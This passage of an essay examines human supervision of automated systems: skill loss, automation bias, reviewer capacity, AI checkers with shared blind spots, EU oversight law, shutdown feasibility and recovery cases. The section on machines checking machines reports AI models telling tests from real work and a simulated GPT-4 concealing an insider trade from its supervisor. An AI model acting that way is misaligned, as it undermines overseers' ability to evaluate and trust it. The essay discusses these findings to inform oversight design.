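In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so they handle the hardest situations with little practice.

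Experienced operators move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the process swing above and below the target. This skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may perform like a beginner. An emergency also demands more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong.

Operators who take over suddenly also know too little about what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, Bainbridge noted, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that.

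Experiments show that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down figures without taking them in.

Supervision is even harder if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person. The operator cannot check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

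She suggested having operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise regularly on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to cover general ways of solving problems. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She also feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. The water officers of northern Victoria, who learned their sections from one another, had such skills.

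### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to move the controls) switched off. Most could still fly reasonably well without these aids. During the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases without the aids, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

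The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight without the navigation computer. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot avoided all the errors the researchers counted. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they had trouble remembering to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

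Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered most made the most navigation errors. Inattention may have weakened their skills, or they may always have been less careful pilots. The study had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show how much they had forgotten.

A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that many pilots are deficient in basic hand-flying skills, Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study*. This is less encouraging than the simulator study's result, but the two may be compatible, because everyone in the simulator study had practised hand-flying extensively in early training. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if training changed.

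The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) credits automation with making flying safer but warns that using it continuously does not maintain pilots' manual skills. It encourages airlines to provide manual flying practice but does not require them to. Some European airlines insist on full automation except at take-off and landing.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the just over 20 airlines surveyed admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly manually. Some pilots avoid practising manual flying because software that monitors each flight might flag their imprecision. A company that monitors the people who supervise its machines too strictly may therefore discourage the practice they need.

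### Endoscopists on the days without AI

Medicine allows a more direct test, because hospitals can switch the AI off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points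 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, although the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. He suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. They may also have been tired, since the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

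A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
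| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, particularly because several less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

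Pedersen and colleagues point out that timing could explain the conflict, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any harm may therefore wear off once people return to unaided work. That would help in a planned return to manual work, but less so in an emergency, when the person taking over has been relying on the machine until that minute.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

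Supervisors who have kept all their skills may still not use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several tests of this bias among doctors.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work.

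A machine's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but the same failure would matter in a control room, where operators may take the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well.

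Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them faulty advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the training might still have reduced the effect. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review of AI in medicine.

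AI can improve a service as a whole even when the people checking it are a weak defence against its mistakes. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. It also cut the readers' workload by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. People also have trouble catching mistakes in advice they believe is human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

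### What a supervisor has to be able to do

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. This loop can break at any point. Sensing fails if the information is wrong, too coarse or too late. A poor harvest in August, for example, reveals a sowing error that somebody needed to correct in spring. Decisions can be too rigid, and interventions can come at the wrong moment or in the wrong place.

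The pilots in the 747 simulator went through this loop when Casner and colleagues secretly made every airspeed instrument give a false reading. All 16 said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the fault. But 15 also followed the false reading until the aircraft came close to stalling and a warning shook the controls. At the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five increased thrust. Half of the pilots triggered the warning between four and 13 times. They noticed the problem quickly but took too long to understand it and did only part of what it required.

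A supervisor also needs a different response for each kind of disturbance, a requirement the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A supervisor with R effective responses can correct at most R kinds of disturbance, counting disturbances that share a remedy as one kind.

Suppose the district's irrigation system can go wrong in four ways:

- A gate sticks open, and someone has to close another gate upstream.
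- A sensor reads too low, and someone has to switch to a second sensor.
- A software update misreads farmers' orders, and someone has to restore the old version.
- A motor wears out, and someone has to fit a new one.

A supervisor whose only control is a stop button has one response to all four faults. Stopping the system may prevent a flood, but it leaves the fields dry. The district could add a control for each fault, but a control helps only if somebody can use it properly. If the panel has a switch marked "manual" and nobody on the shift has ever set the gates by hand, the supervisor does not really have that response. Loss of skill therefore reduces the variety of available responses even when the equipment stays the same.

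Designers can also reduce the number of disturbances or make them easier to see. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. In the irrigation system, a pump might run harder and harder to make up for a leak while the water level on the screen stays normal.

### Two reviewers and 10,000 decisions

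Even a perfect supervisor can review only a limited number of decisions. This problem differs from staffing a remote control centre, where machines signal for help when they get stuck, because a machine may not detect its own mistakes.

Suppose the district's machines make 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 minutes, or about 42 people working eight hours without a break. Two people could review 480 decisions in the same eight hours, or 4.8%. The table's figures are for reviewers who choose decisions at random and recognise every error they see.

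| Reviewers | Share of decisions reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of 20 similar errors | Chance of seeing a single disastrous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 63% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 24% | More than 99% | 24% |
| 21 | 50% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 42 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two reviewers will probably find a fault that affects 20 decisions a day, and if it persists for five days, their chance of seeing it exceeds 99%. But they will almost certainly miss a single disastrous decision. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the reviewers recognise every error in front of them, and attention tends to lapse during eight hours of reviewing mostly correct decisions. If the reviewers recognised only half of the errors, their chance of catching at least one of the 20 in a day would fall from 63% to 38%.

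The reviewers could do better by choosing which decisions to look at. Suppose 300 of the decisions would be hard to reverse, such as those that draw down an aquifer or spray a pesticide near a well. Two people could check all 300 in ten hours between them and spend their remaining six hours on 180 of the others. They would then see every hard-to-reverse decision, provided somebody had listed it as one. If the machine draws up the list, the reviewers also need to sample the decisions it left off.

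Some failures show up only across many decisions. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have known these rates. A district might learn more from a reviewer who compares the predicted and actual harvest across 200 fields than from one who inspects 200 separate watering decisions.

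### When human checking becomes the scarce input

Some economists think that this shortage of checking will limit a whole automated economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that machines' work is becoming cheap much faster than people's ability to verify it. Their model gives each task two costs:

c_A = H / [K_C (A + K_IP)] and c_H = w t / S.

The cost of automating a task, c_A, rises with the task's complexity H and falls with computing power K_C, public knowledge A and private knowledge K_IP. The cost of verifying the work, c_H, rises with the expert's wage w and the time t until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and falls with the expert's experience S. Doubling the expert's experience halves the cost of verification if the wage stays the same. More computing power makes automation cheaper but does not appear in the formula for verification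 cost.

Machine work counts as productive in the model only if it costs less than human work and if checking it costs less than people are willing to pay. The share of machine labour that passes both tests is s_v, so the supply of useful labour on measurable tasks is

L_m = T_m + s_v L_a,

where T_m is human time spent on those tasks and L_a is machine labour. Suppose people supply 10 units and machines 100, of which people can verify 30%. The total is 40. If machine labour grows tenfold but the verifiable share falls to 5%, the total is only 60. The other 950 units of machine labour use up resources and add nothing of value.

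The model then combines L_m with L_nm, people's capacity for work that nobody yet has a measure for, including this kind of checking. L_nm equals experience multiplied by the time experts spend on this work. If L_m and L_nm count equally, effective labour is the square root of L_m × L_nm. Raising L_m from 40 to 60 then increases effective labour by 22%, but if experience also halves, effective labour falls by 13% instead.

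Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink because of a "missing junior loop". Beginners become experts by doing routine work, so companies that automate that work stop producing experts. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The remaining experts face a "codifier's curse", since each correction they make can become training data for the system that replaces them. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of control-room operators, and Catalini and colleagues extend it to the whole economy.

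The assumption that unverified work adds nothing useful is too strong for most production. Wheat is edible even if nobody checked the machine that sowed it. Suppose machines make the right decision 98% of the time and each right decision adds 1 unit of value. Unchecked decisions still add value on average unless each mistake loses more than 49 units. Everyday errors, such as ordering too many bolts, lose far less than that. The model fits rare disasters much better, because a mistake like poisoning the water supply loses far more.

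Verification is also scarce partly because of how the model defines it. Once somebody turns a check into something measurable, such as an automated test of a computer program, it counts as execution instead. Human verification is then whatever nobody has managed to automate. It can remain essential while taking up less and less of people's time, so the definition alone doesn't establish that there will be a bottleneck.

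The cost of checking may also be less fixed than the formula implies. A farmer waits months for the harvest but can dig up a few seeds the same afternoon to see whether the machine sowed them at the right depth. In the Swedish screening trial, AI reduced the human work of reading mammograms, and more cancers were found. Catalini and colleagues recommend better tools for observing machines, practice in simulations, and systems that switch to cautious behaviour when oversight weakens. Their argument is most convincing for decisions whose effects take years to appear and are hard to undo.

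### Machines that check machines

An obvious way to increase checking is to use AI. AI supervisors could review all 10,000 decisions every day without getting bored and pass a few dozen doubtful ones to people. They could also be fast enough to stop a decision before it took effect.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. Suppose the district's machines make 100 errors a day and each AI checker misses 10% of them. If the checkers' misses are unrelated, one checker leaves ten errors and two leave one. But if 20 of the errors come from something false that all the systems learned from similar training data, no checker can detect those 20, and adding more checkers won't remove them.

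| Number of AI checkers | Errors left if misses are unrelated | Errors left if all share a blind spot for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

The first checker is well worth having in either case. Additional checkers of the same kind catch almost none of the errors they share, though their unanimous approval may look reassuring. How many errors AI systems share has to be measured, and it probably varies between tasks. Human experts who trained together also share errors.

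The best remedy is a check that could fail in a different way. A district might use another company's model, but a different source of evidence would be better still, such as weighing the grain or sending someone to look at the field. Supervisors could also slip known errors into the decisions under review and count how many the AI checkers or human reviewers catch. Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. People would therefore need to know that some of the cases were tests.

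Planted errors are less informative if the system can tell a test from real work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were doing this more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model may also hide its reasons. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which the language model GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and concealed the real reason from its supervisor.

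Many AI monitors and their users rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are getting harder to monitor. This gives farms another reason to check soil, water and grain as well as the model's explanations, since an explanation of why the model watered a field doesn't show that the soil is wet.

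### What European law asks of a supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

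These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water or electricity. It probably would not include software that only decided how much wheat a district should grow, even if residents depended heavily on the result.

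A supervisor who signs off decisions without understanding them or being able to change them would not satisfy these articles. The case of the two reviewers with 10,000 decisions is less clear, because the Act does not set a maximum number of decisions per person or require supervisors to prove that they could do the work unaided. A company could argue that two trained people with good alarms are proportionate to the risk. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, given that 20 hours of training did not stop the 44 doctors from following bad advice.

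For a driverless tractor, the more specific law is the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which allows remote supervision and applies from 20 January 2027. Where a self-driving machine needs supervision, the supervisor must receive an accurate view of its movements and a warning of any danger requiring intervention, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is off. That function may allow the supervisor only to start the machine, stop it or bring it to a safe state. These rules are sensible protection for people in the tractor's path, but they give the supervisor very little variety, in Ashby's terms. A supervisor who saw the tractor sowing the wrong crop could only stop it.

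## Could people stop or take back a system that feeds them?

A supervisor can halt one tractor for an afternoon and lose very little, but halting every farm machine in a district until someone replaces the software is much harder, because the residents need food in the meantime.

To stop a production system, people need the authority to give the order, the technical means to carry it out, and the ability to survive without the system's output. The residents of the farming district could lack any of these. If a foreign company owns the tractors, they may have no right to halt them. If a supplier controls the software, they may have the right but no way to do it. If they have both the right and the means but only a week's food, they can stop the machines but will have to start them again within days.

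Taking a system back requires more than stopping it. Residents who halt the machines for a day to correct a setting only need enough food for that day. If they want to farm by hand or with different machines, they need enough food to last until the replacement is set up.

### Six weeks without machines

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed most of its machines after reading a treatise against them. The treatise argues that machines evolve far faster than living things and that people already spend their lives tending them. Its writer thinks humanity would die out in six weeks if all machines vanished at once, along with every knife, all clothing, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. Since people cannot give up machines completely, he wants them to destroy as many as they can spare before the dependence gets worse. After haggling over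 the cutoff, the Erewhonians scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years.

Butler's estimate that people would die out in six weeks without machines assumes that they lose every machine at once, along with the knowledge needed to rebuild them, which no real shutdown would do. His more useful point is that a machine is easier to give up before people rely on it.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and beds. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects, because educated people think going outside is pointless. Nobody understands the whole Machine, since each engineer knows only his own part. When the bath water starts to stink, people complain and then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, the committee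 in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. Only then does anyone suggest that the inhabitants of Sumatra learn how the central power station in France works.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine breaks down without anyone ordering a shutdown, and the people who depend on it die because they have no other source of air or food. A lack of substitutes is therefore dangerous even if people never want to switch anything off. The door of each room is one of the few things that still works at the end, because it has an ordinary hinge and needs no power.

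Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took up the same worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski argued that people could come to depend on machines without surrendering power to them or having it seized. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept the system running were too complex for any person to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw "some merit" in the reasoning.

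Joy was more afraid of machines and organisms that can copy themselves, because a single accident could multiply. He took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis's answer is not very reassuring, because Forster's characters also get used to everything that happens to them, until their air runs out.

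Kaczynski concludes too quickly that shutting down a system too complex for people to run would be suicide. A town where nobody can run a nuclear reactor can still manage without one if it can get electricity elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more carefully that handing over decisions does not by itself make a loss of human influence permanent, because people may keep alternatives and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

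### Sixty days of food and a crop that takes 120

The residents can take back food production only if their stocks and substitutes last at least as long as it takes to restore production. They can check this with arithmetic.

Suppose the district has food for 60 days, and a crop grown by hand takes 120 days from sowing to harvest. If the residents switched off all the farms, they would run out of food two months before the harvest. The company that supplies the machines can calculate this too, so a threat to switch off the farms is not credible, and the company could ignore the residents' demands and wait.

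Rationing and outside supplies both make stocks last longer. Let S be the stocks, measured in days of normal eating, and R the number of days needed to restore production. During the stop, people eat a share c of their normal diet, and a share q of that normal diet still arrives from elsewhere. Each day then uses up c − q of a normal day's food, so the residents can hold out if

S / (c − q) ≥ R.

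The table starts with a district that would need 30 days to find tools, seed and willing workers before it could sow anything.

| What the residents have arranged | Food still arriving | Ration | Stocks last | Time to restore | Can they hold out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stocks | 0% | 100% | 60 days | 150 days | No |
| Spare tools and trained people as well | 0% | 100% | 60 days | 120 days | No |
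| The same, with half the farms left running | 50% | 100% | 120 days | 120 days | Just |
| The same, with rationing | 50% | 80% | 200 days | 120 days | Yes |

Stopping only half the farms helps more than anything else in the table. But if the fault is in software that every farm uses, the farms still running have it too. A partial shutdown is safest when the farms can run on different software or under local control.

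Spare tools and trained people save the month of preparation but cannot make wheat grow faster, so they help far more if a crop is already in the ground. If the wheat will ripen in 40 days, and the residents have old combine harvesters and people who can drive them, 60 days of food is plenty. A threat that would be empty just before sowing could therefore be credible a few weeks before the harvest.

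A long stop can also lengthen recovery. Suppose the crop survives ten days without water. A stop of nine days would do little harm, but a stop of 15 might kill the crop, and the next harvest would then come at least 135 days after the stop began. If residents spend a fortnight debating whether to restart the pumps, the crop may die before they decide.

Meeting the condition isn't enough if the first harvest is too small. Cotra guessed that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers went back to medieval methods. If hand farming could feed only a tenth of the district, the residents would need enough stocks to last until they had working tractors again, which could take much longer than growing a single crop.

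### The file that took 78 minutes to withdraw

Two recent failures forced people to manage for a while without machines they relied on. Neither was a deliberate shutdown, but both show how long recovery can take when the equipment is intact and people still know how to run it.

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that watches Windows computers for attacks. The update crashed computers, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, and some hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

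CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file. They also needed a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. At 15 minutes each, fixing 8.5 million computers by hand would take about 2.1 million hours of work. Some computers recovered after repeated restarts, so the total was probably lower. CrowdStrike reported six days later that 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

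A similar failure could happen to a fleet of driverless tractors. In the outage, one supplier sent the same mistake to millions of machines at once, and customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the main software could not delay this kind of update. Repairs might be slower on farms, because somebody would have to drive out to each field. The delay could also do more harm than it did in the outage, when no crops depended on the affected computers. An airline can move a passenger from Friday's flight to Tuesday's, but a field that needs water on Friday may not last until Tuesday.

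### Twenty-four seconds and sixteen hours

The electricity grid is a closer match because other production stops without it and it must constantly balance itself. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes this as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage.

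The panel found no single cause. Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* explains that shortly before the blackout, operators had calmed swings in the grid, partly by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. Power lines carrying less electricity tend to run at a higher voltage, so these measures pushed the voltage up. Devices called shunt reactors can bring it down, but Spanish operators switched them by hand and had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

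Generators then began switching off automatically to protect against the high voltage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each shutdown raised it further for the others. Three groups of plants, producing about 2,000 megawatts between them, dropped out within 20 seconds. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The automatic defence system cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but it could not stop a blackout caused by excess voltage.

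Restarting took far longer. Most power stations need electricity to start, so a dead grid depends on a few "black-start" plants that can start without any. Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss* reports that recovery began at 12:44 with hydropower plants. A line from France was live again by 13:35. In Portugal, two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Operators used them to build two separate islands of working grid, and a line from Spain sped up the work from 18:36. They finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, more than 15 hours after the failure. (All these times are Spanish.)

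The blackout is a good model for how automated production could fail. Each generator followed a sensible rule for protecting itself, and together the rules brought down the system. Automated farms could fail in a similar way if they all stopped pumping when the pressure fell, or all ordered the same spare part after a storm. The recovery is a much weaker guide, because a dependent society might lack the conditions that helped it. The plants were mostly undamaged, the neighbouring grids were working, the engineers had spent their careers running the system, and people had food at home.

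The blackout also complicates the case for relying on people as a fallback. According to heise, switching reactors by hand contributed to the failure, and the experts want it automated because seconds count. Although people were no help during the 24 seconds of collapse, they were indispensable in the 15 hours afterwards. A farming district would do better to leave split-second protection to machines and keep its human crews for restarts and repairs.

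### Stopping computers and stopping pumps

An AI company can stop its own research much more easily. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company presented in November 2026, which connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and the output also stops if the system itself goes down.

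The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and agree on what to do. The system also covers only research, not the services customers use. Still, it probably meets all three conditions for stopping. The company has the authority to stop it, has a switch to do so, and can withstand a shutdown, because halting an experiment wastes time and money but doesn't cut off anyone's water.

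When the control system for a research job fails, stopping everything is the safe choice, but a pump that supplies drinking water should keep running at a safe setting if it loses contact with its controller. People then cannot stop the pump by cutting off the controller, which they might want to do if the controller was the problem. One compromise is for each pump to fall back on a simple fixed schedule that somebody standing next to it can change by hand. The pumps might deliver water less efficiently, but people could disconnect the AI controller and still have drinking water.

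This contrast will weaken if farms and waterworks start to run on the same companies' models. A company that can halt its research in 35 seconds might then hesitate for weeks before withdrawing a faulty model from its customers, because stopping the model would also stop the pumps. The third condition would no longer be met, even though the switch still worked.

### What each safeguard costs

The safeguards do different jobs, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

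| Safeguard | What it contributes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Keeps some production going and speeds up repair | Wages, practice, old equipment | Good for recovery (CrowdStrike, Iberia), poor for fast failures (Iberia) |
| Drills | Reveal whether the fallback works | Output lost during the drill | Portugal's black-start plants failed at first |
| Reserves | Give people longer to restore production | Storage and replacing old stock | Simple arithmetic, but only for goods that keep |
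| Several suppliers | Limit how much one mistake can stop | Higher prices, more kinds of spare part | Mixed: computers without CrowdStrike kept working, but many Spanish generators failed together |
| Separable regions | Contain a failure and leave neighbours able to help | Duplicate equipment | Strong: the rest of Europe kept its power |
| Staged handover | Keeps the old method until the new one has proved itself | Running two systems for a time | Indirect: CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages after the outage |
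| Expiring mandates | Force a fresh decision about whether to continue | Uncertainty for investors | Weak |

Grain reserves are cheap. About 650 grams of wheat a day contains enough energy for one person, so 100 residents need roughly four tonnes for 60 days. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, that comes to about $1,000, or $10 each, excluding storage costs. A second 60-day reserve would close the gap between 60 and 120 days. Water is much harder to store. At 100 litres a day each, the same people would need 600,000 litres, which weighs about 150 times as much as the wheat. Storing two months of a region's electricity is harder still. For water and power, equipment that people can restart or run locally is better than a reserve.

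Backup equipment is unreliable if nobody tests it. Digital Substation, a trade publication, calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years, or sooner if a plant significantly changes its voltage regulation or protection systems. Suppose 10% of working backup units develop a hidden fault each year, and a test finds every fault. About 14% of the units would be broken on an average day with tests every three years, compared with about 5% with annual tests. Staff drills need not be expensive. For example, the irrigation operator in Victoria could have its staff run one section of channel by hand in the last week of the season, when a mistake would do the least harm.

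Having several suppliers helps only if their machines fail for different reasons, just as having several AI checkers helps only if they miss different errors. The Spanish generators had different owners, but the same rise in voltage knocked out one after another.

Separate regions cost more to equip, and they should still be connected to one another. The rest of Europe's grid disconnected from Iberia within seconds, which protected everyone else, and the lines from France then helped Spain recover. A farming district similarly needs to be able to block faulty software from its neighbours while still receiving their food.

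In a staged handover, the most important decision is when to remove the old system. Removing old channels, as northern Victoria planned to do, saves upkeep but makes returning to them far more expensive. A cautious owner would keep the old equipment until the new machines had coped with a drought, a flood and a failed update. That might take a decade, and the owner would have to pay for both systems throughout.

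Under an expiring mandate, the machines' permission to run the farms would lapse after, say, five years unless the residents renewed it. The residents would keep the authority to stop the machines, but if they could not eat without them, they would renew the mandate every time. Expiry dates often have little effect even where people have a real choice. The US Congress repeatedly renewed the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, though some finally lapsed in 2020. The mandate would be more useful if renewal depended on passing a drill, such as feeding the district for a month without the main system. The machines would also need to switch to simpler, locally controlled operation when the mandate lapsed, because shutting them off would leave unprepared residents without food.

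### Would competition strip the reserves away?

Idle tractors and full granaries earn nothing in an ordinary year, so firms that do without them can charge less. Suppose fallback equipment costs a farm 3% of its sales each year, and a failure wipes out a full year's sales once every 50 years. Such failures cost the farm an average of 2% of its sales a year, so even if the equipment prevented the entire loss, the farm would save money on average by going without it. The residents who went hungry would lose far more than the farm's sales, but the farm does not bear that loss.

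Something like this happened in Spain before the blackout. The rules required conventional power stations to help control the voltage by matching a target at least 75% of the time, but ENTSO-E found that missing the target had no economic consequences. Some stations missed it, although ENTSO-E says they may have had exemptions. Many generators' protection settings also differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. A legal duty to provide a safeguard may achieve little if nobody tests for compliance or penalizes neglect.

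Competition does much less damage when every seller faces the same obligation. Switzerland requires companies that import staple foods such as rice, sugar and cooking oil to hold emergency stocks, generally enough for three to four months, and levies on the goods help to pay for them. No importer can undercut the others by running down its stocks. If a rule applied to everyone selling food in a country, a firm could not escape it by moving abroad, as the companies in Critch's production web do to avoid strict rules, because its customers would still be in that country.

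Skills and spare machines are harder to protect this way. An inspector can weigh the grain in a warehouse in an afternoon, but the only sure way to find out whether a crew can still run the gates by hand is to turn off the automation and let them try.

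## What work, income and purpose would people have?

A crew that can still run the irrigation gates by hand would have work even in a highly automated district, but most residents would not be on that crew. The others' wages would depend on whether anyone would pay a person for work that a machine can also do. Wages would not fall to nothing, because machines cost money to run and a person who saves that cost is worth paying.

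### A wage tied to the cost of computing

The economic model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can learn to do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit. Compute is still finite at any moment, so compute used for one job is unavailable for another.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing without more of it. If the amount of such work doesn't grow, its value climbs without limit. He gives feeding people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure as likely examples. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests this includes crafts, hospitality and judicial work, and perhaps academic economics.

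In the model, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to conflict with the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. Restrepo replies that if machines did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest, the machines' work would grow with compute while the people's work stayed the same size. At some point, using more compute on the people's tasks would add more to total output than using it on the machines' own.

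From then on, a worker is worth the compute she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills,

wage = A × C and workers' share of income = C × H / (Q + C × H).

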